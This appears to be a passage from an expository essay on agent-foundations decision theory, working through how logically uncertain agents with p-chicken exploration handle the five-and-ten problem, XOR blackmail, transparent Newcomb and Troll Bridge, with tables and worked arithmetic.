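In the five-and-ten problem this makes no difference. Both theories assign $5 to one bill and $10 to the other, and an agent following either theory takes the $10 except when exploring. The same is true of any problem in which utility is a fixed function of the action and no two actions have the same utility. More generally, if an agent takes an action only when it explores, the two formulas give that action the same value. They can give different values to the action the agent normally takes, but only if its payoff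 tends to be different when the agent takes it by exploring.

LIEDT works with either kind of exploration. LICDT works better with Sₙ than with p-chicken. With two actions, a p-chicken agent that has settled on the $10 never takes the $10 *by exploring*, so it gets no new evidence about what would happen if it did.

### Life at the ceiling

An agent using p-chicken occasionally takes the worse action, even after learning which action is better. Suppose it has just learned that the $10 is the better bill. It takes the $10 each round, and its credence that it will do so again rises until it exceeds 0.99. The agent is then too sure of its next action, so it takes the $5. Seeing itself take the $5 makes it a little less sure about the next round, so it takes the $10 again, and its credence starts to rise again.

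The swings in this cycle shrink with time. For this agent, the statement "the agent takes the $10" is true exactly when its credence in taking the $5 is at least 0.01, or equivalently, to a close approximation, when its credence in taking the $10 is at most 0.99. So p-chicken turns a simple preference for the $10 into the threshold program with *p* = 0.99. The credence converges to 0.99, but neither the inductor nor a fast trader can predict whether it will be above or below 0.99 in a given round.

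The ceiling doesn't depend on how good the agent's reasons are. If the better bill were worth a million dollars, the agent's credence in taking it would still stop at 0.99, because the first step of the rule uses only the credences and comes before any comparison of payoffs. More evidence can't raise the ceiling either, however certain it makes the agent that the $10 is the better choice.

In an ordinary problem, the agent loses little by following this rule. Over 10,000 rounds, it takes the $10 about 9,900 times and the $5 about 100 times, for an average of $9.95 a round. The average loss per round is ε times the difference between the two payoffs, or 5 cents in this case. The loss can be much larger if the other action is dangerous. If that action cost the agent $1,000 instead of paying $5, the agent's average payoff would be −10 cents a round, even long after it had learned to avoid the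 action. A smaller ε reduces the loss proportionally, but evidence about the neglected action then comes in more slowly. Garrabrant agreed with a listener who called it awful to need such a rule for the sake of accurate beliefs, but added that the agent isn't pretending, since it really does take these actions with probability ε.

The figure of ε assumes that the earlier rounds the agent has observed are a fair sample of the rounds on which its rule decides. All of the agent's evidence comes from those rounds, which Garrabrant describes as the explorations of simpler versions of the same agent. The assumption holds in the five-and-ten problem because both bills are on the table in every round, whatever the agent would do with them. It fails when a predictor decides whether to make an offer based on how it predicts the agent would respond.

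## XOR blackmail: refusing to pay because one expects to pay

In XOR blackmail, a predictor writes to the agent to ask for money, and it decides whether to write by forecasting how the agent would answer. The predictor is honest and never wrong. Before writing, it finds out whether a rare disaster has struck, which the agent can't yet see, and whether the agent would pay on receiving the letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of these two things is true, and it explains this rule in the letter. Paying costs the agent 1, and the disaster costs it 2. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.)

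| | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | the letter comes, the agent pays and loses 1 | no letter, the agent loses 2 |
| The agent would refuse | no letter, the agent loses nothing | the letter comes, the agent refuses and loses 2 |

The agent's answer doesn't affect how often the disaster strikes or how much it costs. If the disaster has probability *d*, an agent that would always pay loses (1 − *d*) · 1 + *d* · 2 = 1 + *d* per round on average, and one that would always refuse loses 2*d*. Refusing is therefore cheaper whenever *d* is below 1.

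The word "blackmail" is a little misleading, because the predictor threatens nothing and does not cause the disaster. Soares and Fallenstein published the case as the Evidential Blackmail problem. Their agent trades on the stock market and estimates a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code asks it for $100 million, under the rule just described. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the name XOR Blackmail for a version in which the disaster is a termite infestation that costs $1,000,000 and the predictor asks for $1,000.

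### Why EDT pays and CDT refuses

An EDT agent evaluates each action given that the letter has come. Because the letter is true, paying implies no disaster and a loss of 1, while refusing implies a disaster and a loss of 2. The agent therefore pays. A predictor that knows this can collect money in every round without a disaster, which is nearly all of them.

Ellery Eells's tickle defence and Richard Jeffrey's ratification both try to stop EDT from making such choices by having the agent take its self-knowledge into account. According to the tickle defence, an agent that already knows its own inclinations gets no further evidence about their causes by acting on them. Under ratification, the agent may only choose an action that it would still prefer if it were confident of taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither helps against the letter. Once the letter has come, the agent pays if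 and only if there is no disaster, and self-knowledge doesn't change that. An agent that expects to pay still finds paying better than refusing, so paying also passes Jeffrey's test. *New paper* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, contrasts this case with the smoking lesion, an older problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. Amendments that get EDT to smoke in that problem don't get it to refuse in this one.

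According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential agent would refuse to pay only if it had zero credence that it would pay. In that case, it could not condition on paying.

CDT refuses. In the notation that Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use for the termite version,

P(infestation | do(pay)) = P(infestation | do(not pay)) = P(infestation)

where "do" marks CDT's cut between an action and its causes. If the agent's credence in the disaster is *p*, paying is worth −2*p* − 1 and refusing is worth −2*p*, so refusing wins by 1 whatever *p* is.

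Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent also refuses to pay. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's forecast. Soares explains the result in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Because the predictor is accurate, an agent that refuses gets the letter exactly when its house has termites, and an agent that pays gets it exactly when its house doesn't. The agent therefore has to decide whether getting the letter only when its house is sound is worth $1,000.

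CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but they differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. Consider an agent that has refused and does have termites. Under CDT, if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and had termites, and it would have been $1,000 poorer. The predictor would then have been wrong, although it is assumed to be infallible. Under FDT, the letter would not have come if the agent had paid.

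Agents that refuse to pay lose less overall than agents that pay. Suppose the disaster strikes one agent in a hundred, and take 10,000 agents of each type. Of the payers, 9,900 get letters and lose 1 each, while the other 100 get no letter and lose 2 each, for a total of 10,100. Of the refusers, 100 get letters and lose 2 each, and the other 9,900 lose nothing, for a total of 200. Paying can look better if one compares only the agents that receive letters, since those payers lose 1 and those refusers lose 2. But the predictor sends letters only to payers who escape the disaster and refusers who suffer it.

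Soares and Levinstein think the case shows that EDT is fatally flawed, though they expect some readers to feel tempted to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the case supports the philosopher David Lewis's old charge that EDT recommends managing the news instead of the facts. They prefer their own example because it needs no exotic predictor. In it, a prisoner pays a dollar to rig a warning light so that it gives him less information about whether his captors will torture him.

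### LICDT and LIEDT learn to pay

These verdicts apply to agents that understand the whole problem from the start. LICDT and LIEDT have to learn what follows from each action over many rounds. Abram Demski proved that LICDT comes to pay, even though it is the causal one and would be expected to refuse.

In his version, the disaster has probability 0.01, and the agent's inductor can't predict it any better than that. Let Dₙ be the statement that the disaster strikes in round *n*, Aₙ the statement that the agent would pay if it received the letter, and Lₙ the statement that the letter comes. Then

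- Lₙ is true if and only if exactly one of Dₙ and Aₙ is true
- Uₙ = −2 · [Dₙ] − [Lₙ and Aₙ]

where a bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. (Demski's own formulas use the agent's actual payment in place of Aₙ. Read literally, they leave no consistent outcome when the disaster strikes an agent that pays only on receiving a letter. If the letter comes, the agent pays, and the letter should have stayed away. If it doesn't come, the agent doesn't pay, and the letter should have come. The statement has to be about how the agent *would* answer.)

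Demski's proof is short:

1. LICDT values an action by what happened in rounds when it took that action by exploring.
2. Whenever the letter came and the agent explored by paying, there was no disaster, and the agent lost 1.
3. Whenever the letter came and the agent explored by refusing, there was a disaster, and the agent lost 2.
4. The inductor learns both patterns, so the agent's conditional expectations approach −1 for paying and −2 for refusing.
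5. When it isn't exploring, the agent therefore pays.

Exploration fails as a substitute for the random assignment used in medical trials because the agent explores by following its own program, which a perfect predictor can run. If an official in a drug trial knew in advance who would get the drug, and admitted only healthy people to that group and only sick people to the other, the drug would look highly effective however carefully the doctors had randomised.

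Demski also claims, without proof, that LIEDT pays when the predictor is perfect. LIEDT conditions on the action in all letter rounds, not only exploration rounds, but gets the same values of −1 and −2.

He adds that both agents refuse if the predictor bases its forecast only on the agent's own credence. The agent's action then gives no further evidence about the forecast, or therefore about the disaster, as in Newcomb's problem with the same kind of predictor, so paying would only cost the agent 1 more.

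### The argument that p-chicken leads to refusal

Demski's theorem covers only rounds in which the agent isn't exploring, and his agents explore using the self-referential sentence Sₙ. He later noticed that LICDT and LIEDT can end up refusing if they explore by p-chicken instead. The argument is easiest to follow for LIEDT.

It concerns the response frequency *f*, which is the share of all rounds, including those without a letter, in which the agent receives the letter and pays. Demski assumes that the disaster is much less probable than ε, and argues by contradiction:

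1. Suppose that *f* is at least ε.
2. The letter comes only if the agent would pay or the disaster has struck. The disaster is much rarer than ε, so the agent pays in almost all the rounds in which a letter comes.
3. The agent sees how it answers each letter, so after enough rounds it learns this pattern. On receiving a letter, its credence that it will pay rises above 1 − ε.
4. This is above the ceiling, so p-chicken makes the agent refuse.
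5. The predictor foresees the refusal and sends no letter unless the disaster has struck. The agent then gets few letters and pays none of them, so *f* can't be at least ε.

So *f* is below ε. In most rounds, the predictor runs the agent on the letter, finds that it would refuse, and doesn't write.

The agent still expects −1 if it pays and −2 if it refuses, so it pays whenever its credence in paying is too low to trigger p-chicken. When that credence is high enough, p-chicken makes the agent refuse before it compares the two expectations. Yudkowsky and Soares held that only a credence of zero in paying could save an evidential agent from this letter, but their claim is about agents that follow EDT alone. With p-chicken added, a credence above 0.99 in paying also saves the agent.

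Step 5 describes a long-run average, in which the agent pays in response to some letters and refuses others. If it refused every letter, it would learn that it does so, its credence in paying would fall, and p-chicken would no longer prevent the payment it prefers. Instead, as Demski points out, its credence keeps reaching the ceiling. How often it pays depends on how rare the disaster is.

### How rare the disaster has to be

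Demski gives no figures. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is not his, but it uses only his premises.

In the long run, the agent pays a letter in a fraction *f* of all rounds. It refuses a letter only when the disaster has struck, so it does that in a fraction *d* of rounds at most. Of all the letters it receives, it therefore pays a share of at least

*f* / (*f* + *d*)

The agent learns this share, because it finds out how it answered each letter before the next one comes. Its credence in paying, given a letter, can't stay above 1 − ε. So *f* / (*f* + *d*) is at most 1 − ε, and solving for *f* gives

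*f* ≤ *d*(1 − ε) / ε

With ε = 0.01, the agent can pay at most 99 letters for every disaster.

Demski concluded that *f* is below ε. The bound guarantees this only if *d*(1 − ε)/ε is below ε, so *d* must be below ε²/(1 − ε), or roughly ε². This is a stronger condition than being much rarer than ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and *d* is 0.001, a tenth of ε. If the agent pays in 1 percent of rounds, its credence in paying, given a letter, only has to be at least 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91. That is under the ceiling of 0.99, so p-chicken need not trigger and there is no contradiction in step 4. Demski does ask for a "sufficiently rare" disaster, and the argument works if that means a probability below roughly ε², which is about 1 in 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

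One more assumption turns the bound into an estimate. Let *q* be the disposition frequency, the share of all rounds in which the agent would pay if the letter came. Assume that the disaster is independent of what the agent would do, which is reasonable if the agent can't predict disasters. Paid letters then come in a fraction *q*(1 − *d*) of rounds, and refused letters in a fraction (1 − *q*)*d*. The agent prefers to pay, so its credence in paying rises until it reaches the ceiling, where the ratio of paid to refused letters is (1 − ε)/ε. Therefore

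*q* / (1 − *q*) = [(1 − ε)/ε] × [*d*/(1 − *d*)]

For ε = 0.01, this gives the following values.

| Disaster probability *d* | Upper bound on *f* | Disposition frequency *q* | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000099 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The average loss from payments and disasters together is *q*(1 − *d*) + 2*d*. At *d* = 0.01, the probability Demski used in his theorem, the bound rules out almost nothing, and the agent would pay in half of all rounds. The agent reliably refuses only in the last two rows.

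### How the agent can be well calibrated and still nearly always refuse

At *d* = 0.0001, the agent pays 99 percent of the letters it gets, and it would refuse in 99 percent of the predictor's simulations. Both figures are correct, because they are shares of different things. In a million rounds, they come about like this:

| | Rounds | Disasters among them | Letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | 9,804 | 1 | 9,803, all paid |
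| The agent would refuse | 990,196 | 99 | 99, all refused |

The agent gets 9,902 letters and pays in response to 9,803 of them, or 99.0 percent, so its credence of 0.99 that it will pay when it opens a letter is accurate. It would have refused in another 990,097 rounds, but it received no letter in those rounds.

The agent can know that it would refuse in 99 percent of rounds and still expect to pay once a letter has come, because the letter is very strong evidence that it will pay. Before the letter comes, the odds that it would pay in a given round are about 1 to 101. The letter comes in 9,999 out of 10,000 rounds in which it would pay, but in only 1 out of 10,000 of the others. Multiplying the odds by 9,999 makes them 99 to 1 in favour of paying. So telling the agent the true value of *q* would not lower its credence that it will pay, and p-chicken responds to the credence it has after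 seeing the letter.

A cruder learner shows how the two shares arise over time. Suppose its credence in paying is the share of past letters that it has paid, with ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.0001 as before. While this share is at or below 0.99, the agent pays, a letter comes in nearly every round, and the share slowly rises. Once the share is above 0.99, the agent would refuse, so the letters stop. The share then stays the same for about 10,000 rounds on average, until a disaster brings a letter that the agent refuses, and the share drops back below 0.99. A payment raises the share by only 1/99 as much as a refusal lowers it, so the agent has to pay about 99 letters before the share passes 0.99 again. It would therefore pay in about 99 rounds out of every 10,099, or 0.98 percent, which matches the value of *q* in the table.

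The price in a logical inductor's market moves by much smaller and less regular steps, but traders face the same imbalance. They bet on whether the agent will pay, and the bets are void if no letter comes. When the price is a little below 99 cents, the agent pays, a letter almost always comes, and anyone who bought at that price makes money at once. When the price is a little above 99 cents, the agent would refuse, so anyone who sold would make money if a letter came, but none comes in 9,999 rounds out of 10,000. The upward pressure on the price is therefore much stronger than the downward pressure, and the price spends most rounds very slightly above the ceiling. Garrabrant's rich trader kept its money in a similar way, except that its bets went unsettled because the agent never took the required action, whereas here they go unsettled because the predictor doesn't send the letter.

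The occasional disasters matter because the agent refuses only the letters that come with them, and those refusals are the only evidence that brings its credence in paying back down.

Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if a predictor forecasts an agent by simulating it, the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, since a simulation that could tell would be useless as a forecast. In the example above, the agent's program reads a letter a million times in simulation and 9,902 times in reality. If the agent considered that it might be in a simulation, seeing a letter would no longer prove that the predictor had sent one. Treutlein thinks this reasoning makes an agent choose more as if it did not yet know where it was in the problem. Demski's agent instead treats the letter as an established fact about the current round, and it learns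 only from letters that actually arrive.

### A good result for a bad reason

Demski thinks the refusal is good but calls the agent's reason for it "bonkers", since the agent refuses because it thinks it will pay. The claim that the refusal is good holds up fairly well for rare disasters. With ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.0001, the average losses per round are as follows.

| Agent | Lost in payments | Lost in disasters | Total |
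|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 1.0001 |
| Prefers to pay, but follows p-chicken | 0.0098 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

P-chicken saves the agent about 99 percent of what it would otherwise waste on payments. The agent still loses about 50 times as much as one that always refuses, almost entirely through wasted payments. The letters are also less useful to it. An agent that always refuses can treat a letter as a reliable and free warning of disaster, whereas an agent that follows p-chicken knows when it opens one that the chance of disaster is only 1 percent.

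In this problem, with these payoffs, the agent's reason for refusing doesn't affect how well it does. The predictor responds only to what the agent would do, so an agent that would refuse is safe from most of the letters. The reason matters when the payoffs change, because the formula for *q* doesn't include them. As long as the agent prefers to pay, it refuses exactly as often whether the predictor asks for 1.9 or a millionth of that. It would refuse just as often if the predictor sent back something worth 10 for every payment, which would make paying the right answer. The agent forfeits a prize in transparent Newcomb in much this way.

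The agent also learns nothing from its refusals that could give it a better reason for refusing. There is a disaster whenever it refuses a letter and none whenever it pays, so its experience keeps confirming the two conditional expectations that make it want to pay. Those expectations are accurate, but if CDT and FDT are right about this case, the agent is wrong to treat them as a guide to what paying would achieve, and receiving more letters cannot correct that mistake.

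The good result also depends on how much the agent explores. A smaller ε reduces the loss from p-chicken in an ordinary problem, but in XOR blackmail it raises the ceiling and lets the agent pay more often. If the designer cuts ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 while *d* stays at 0.0001, *q* rises from about 0.01 to 0.5, and the agent's average loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.50 per round.

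## Transparent Newcomb: the same refusal loses the prize

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it finds that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would take that box alone.

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes only the large box (one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
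| The agent takes both (two-boxing) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the idea to an earlier variant by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the agent opens the opaque box and sees what it holds before deciding whether to take the thousand.

The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the large box full. If it simply forecast whether the agent will one-box, an agent could make every forecast false by one-boxing when the large box is empty and two-boxing when it is full (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*).

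### The case for each choice

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the likely winnings as the central argument for one-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem, and the fixed contents of the boxes as the central argument for two-boxing. In the transparent version, the agent can see the contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same choice. If the box is full, an agent following either theory compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes.

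Agents that reason this way hardly ever see a full box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that would two-box on seeing a full box wins an average of 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box, and take both boxes if the large one is empty, wins an average of 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $1,000 = $990,010. An agent following FDT one-boxes even when it sees a full box, reasoning that if its decision procedure told it to take both, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty.

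Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay to be blindfolded, because it would one-box and get rich if it couldn't see inside the box. They also compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone dying in the desert only if she expects to receive $1,000 once they reach the city. Paying her after the rescue has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 behind, yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.

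Two-boxers don't accept that the winnings settle the matter. David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agent does better depends on how one measures success. Whether the box is full or empty, a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer facing the same box. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

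Greene thinks the two sides are imagining different experiments. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing gains $1,000. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing gain nearly $1 million. Demski's argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because it applies even to an agent that wants to one-box.

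### Why the full boxes stop

Demski's agent follows p-chicken, faces the problem in every round, and treats what it sees as an established fact. The predictor is perfect. He argues as follows:

1. The agent sees a full box only in rounds in which it would one-box on seeing one. So it one-boxes every time it sees a full box.
2. Suppose it sees infinitely many full boxes. It learns the pattern, so its credence that it will one-box, given a full box, approaches 1.
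3. P-chicken doesn't allow this. Once the credence is above 1 − ε, the agent two-boxes.
4. So the agent sees only finitely many full boxes, and after the last one it sees empty boxes for ever.

The predictor goes on checking in every round, and each time it finds that the agent would two-box.

The argument also works in terms of the traders in the agent's logical inductor. Let ε be 0.01. Whenever the agent sees a full box, its credence in one-boxing can't be above about 0.99, or it would have two-boxed and the predictor would have left the box empty. A trader that buys a share in "the agent one-boxes" therefore pays at most about 99 cents and always receives $1. If there were infinitely many full boxes, the trader could make unlimited gains at bounded risk, which a logical inductor rules out.

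The argument doesn't establish how many full boxes the agent sees, but we can get a rough estimate from a cruder learner. Suppose that after seeing *k* full boxes and one-boxing each time, its credence in one-boxing on the next is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), and that it prefers to one-box. With ε = 0.01, it sees 99 full boxes. Its credence is then 100/101, just over the ceiling, so it would two-box on the next one, and it never sees another full box. Over a million rounds it wins about $1,100 a round, while an agent that always one-boxed would win $1,000,000 a round.

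In XOR blackmail, a similar learner recovers because a disaster eventually occurs, and it gets the letter and refuses to pay, which lowers its credence that it will pay. In transparent Newcomb, the agent would refuse a full box but never sees itself do so, so its credence doesn't change.

Exploration doesn't work either. If the agent would explore by two-boxing when it sees a full box, the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that an experiment can reveal what an action causes only if someone outside the system assigns the actions in a way that a predictor could not have foreseen. P-chicken fails this condition because it is part of the agent's own program, which the predictor runs.

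The agent therefore never tests its estimate of what two-boxing would pay when the box is full, just as the agent in Garrabrant's construction never tests its estimate for the $10 bill. The full boxes run out whether the estimate is too low or correct. If it is too low, the agent prefers to one-box, and p-chicken eventually stops it from doing so. If the agent correctly expects $1,001,000, it prefers to two-box, and it sees no full box unless p-chicken makes it one-box.

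### A predictor that makes mistakes

Demski considers only a perfect predictor. The following extension to a fallible one is not his. Suppose the predictor is wrong with probability *e*, independently of what the agent would do, and let *q* again be the disposition frequency, here the share of all rounds in which the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. The agent then sees a full box and one-boxes in a fraction *q*(1 − *e*) of rounds. It sees a full box and two-boxes in a fraction (1 − *q*)*e*, because the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. The ceiling limits the ratio of the one to the other to (1 − ε)/ε, so at most

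*q* / (1 − *q*) = [(1 − ε)/ε] × [*e*/(1 − *e*)]

This is the formula from XOR blackmail, with the predictor's error in place of the disaster. For ε = 0.01, it gives the following values. The winnings exclude rounds in which the agent explores by one-boxing on an empty box, which cost it less than $10 a round on average.

| Predictor's error *e* | Highest possible *q* | Average winnings at that *q* | Average winnings if the agent always one-boxed on a full box |
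|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | $833,500 | $900,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | $500,500 | $990,010 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | $91,900 | $999,001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | $10,900 | $999,900 |

With a better predictor, an agent that has no ceiling and one-boxes on every full box earns more money, but an agent at the ceiling earns less. This is because a better predictor makes a full box stronger evidence that the agent will one-box, and p-chicken makes the agent act against that evidence.

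A slightly worse predictor would not be enough for the agent to get much of the prize back, though the table might suggest otherwise. The formula gives only how often the ceiling *allows* the agent to one-box, and the agent must also prefer to do so. LIEDT and LICDT are updateful, meaning that they choose an act after taking the observation into account. With *e* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.5, such an agent two-boxes in front of a full box about once in 200 rounds and receives $1,001,000. It learns that, given a full box, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, and from then on it prefers to two-box.

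P-chicken then works in the opposite direction. The agent's credence in one-boxing on a full box falls to ε, and the agent one-boxes only when its credence drops below that. The ratio of one-boxing to two-boxing in front of full boxes is ε/(1 − ε), so with both ε and *e* at 0.01, the agent would one-box in about one round in 9,800. It would win about $11,100 a round, compared with $11,000 if it always two-boxed, so p-chicken earns it about $100 a round.

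A theorem about reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the value of each action from the rewards they receive. It proves that such an agent cannot converge to a policy (a rule that fixes which action follows each observation) unless every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. One-boxing when the box is full fails this test, because an agent with that policy would then get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

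The ceiling therefore mainly harms an agent that has a lasting reason to one-box. An updateless agent is one example, because it chooses a policy based on its value before seeing the box. If this agent's program also begins with p-chicken, the rule overrides its choice as soon as it becomes too sure that it will one-box, and the limits in the table fully apply.

### Four conditions for the refusal

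The two problems differ mainly in what the refusal costs.

| | XOR blackmail | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| When the offer comes | if the agent would pay or there is a disaster, but not both | if the agent would one-box on a full box |
| Why an agent that prefers to accept refuses | it is too sure that it will pay | it is too sure that it will one-box |
| How an agent that would refuse can still get the offer | through a disaster | through a mistake by the predictor |
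| Who gains from the refusal | the agent, which keeps its money | whoever puts up the million |

In both problems, the refusal depends on four conditions: the predictor is accurate, its forecast of the agent's response determines what the agent observes, the agent learns only from what it actually observes, and the agent's credence in its own action has an upper limit. Dropping any one of these conditions changes the result.

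If the predictor in transparent Newcomb is no better than a coin toss, *e* is 0.5 and the formula gives *q* = 0.99. A full box is then no evidence of what the agent will do. The ceiling has only its ordinary effect, and an agent that prefers to one-box does so in 99 out of 100 full-box rounds.

Even a perfect predictor does little harm if its forecast doesn't affect what the agent sees. In the original Newcomb's problem, the large box is opaque, so the agent can't see whether it holds the million. The forecast determines how much the agent gets, but the agent faces the same choice in every round, including those in which p-chicken makes it two-box. It sees that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so it prefers to one-box. With ε = 0.01, it wins $990,010 a round on average.

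Suppose next that the agent could also learn from the predictor's simulations. Telling it their results isn't enough, because if it accepts as a fact that a perfect predictor has filled the box, this proves that it will one-box, however many simulated refusals it knows about. But the agent might consider, as Treutlein suggests for the letter case, that it could itself be in a simulation. Its program reads a full box once per round in simulation, and again in reality if the real box is full. On average, 2*q* of the 1 + *q* readings per round end in one-boxing. Setting 2*q*/(1 + *q*) equal to the ceiling of 0.99 gives a *q* of about 0.98, so the real box could be full in about 98 percent of rounds. The agent also has a reason to one-box, since in the simulation its answer determines whether the real box will be full.

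Without p-chicken, the agent's credence in one-boxing can rise to 1, and if it prefers to one-box, it gets the million in every round. But with a perfect predictor, this preference depends on the agent's estimate of what two-boxing would pay, which it never tests. An agent that learns the true payoff, perhaps by deducing it from the problem's rules, prefers to two-box and sees only empty boxes. Removing p-chicken therefore secures the million only for an agent that is wrong about what two-boxing pays, or that doesn't choose by comparing what the two acts pay once the box is full.

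## Troll Bridge: refusing because crossing would be a sign of error

An agent that uses P-chicken loses the million in transparent Newcomb because it would actually act on the rule. The proof-based chicken rule makes an agent take any action that it can prove it won't take. An agent with sound logic never finds such a proof, so it never has to act on the rule. But it can't prove that its own logic is sound, and in a problem called Troll Bridge this is enough to make it refuse to cross a bridge that it would gain from crossing.

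The agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as a fault in its logic. Crossing safely is worth +10, staying is worth 0, and the explosion is worth −10. Sam Eisenstat came up with the problem, and Abram Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

### A proof that the bridge will blow up

In the first version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. Most people think PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

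The agent looks for proofs that an action leads to a particular utility, and takes the action with the highest proven utility. If it finds no proof, it stays. Like Slepnev's modal agent, it has no separate chicken step, but it would still cross if it proved that it won't cross, because it could then also prove that crossing gives +10.

PA can carry out the following argument about this agent.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
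2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its source code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives +10 or 0.
4. PA therefore proves two different utilities for crossing. They can't both be right if the agent crosses, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. It follows that PA also proves that crossing gives +10. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it exists, so PA proves that the agent crosses. With step 4, this makes PA inconsistent.
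6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10.

The agent finds this proof. It also proves that staying gives 0, so it stays.

(Demski's write-up makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order above, which Demski uses in a later version, avoids the problem. Step 5 follows another comment, since the post goes straight from the two utilities to the inconsistency.)

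Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. Demski doesn't criticise it for refusing to cross, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Eisenstat's original problem, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is a choice between two actions and has no troll. Action 1 yields a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. Eisenstat shows that PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2.

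Eisenstat was challenging Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could settle what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Roughly, if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would have happened under A. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to some maximum length. PA can then prove both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10, because the agent doesn't take action 1 and any claim about what follows from it counts as true. The proof that it yields 0 is short, and grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length. The proof that it yields 10 must be longer than the maximum, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would have yielded 0, which seems wrong. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that Eisenstat also found a counterexample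 to a revised version of the conjecture.

### An agent that can weigh risks

Demski gives a version of the problem in which even an agent that acts on probabilities doesn't cross. One might expect such an agent to cross, since it could accept that its logic may be faulty and decide that this is unlikely.

The agent's credences respect logic, so it gives credence 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It decides as follows:

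- If its credence in crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence in staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its credences respect the proof and staying is worth 0, so crossing did not have the higher expected utility. The agent must then have crossed because its credence in crossing was 0, and so the troll blew up the bridge. Hence, if it is provable that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing gives −10, so the agent stays.

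Under the ratio formula, the agent's confidence in its own logic makes no difference. Suppose its credence that it will cross is one in a million. Because it has proved that crossing comes with an explosion, its credence that it will cross *and* the bridge will blow up is also one in a million. The ratio of the two is 1. Lowering the first credence lowers the second by the same factor, so the credence in an explosion, given crossing, is always 1.

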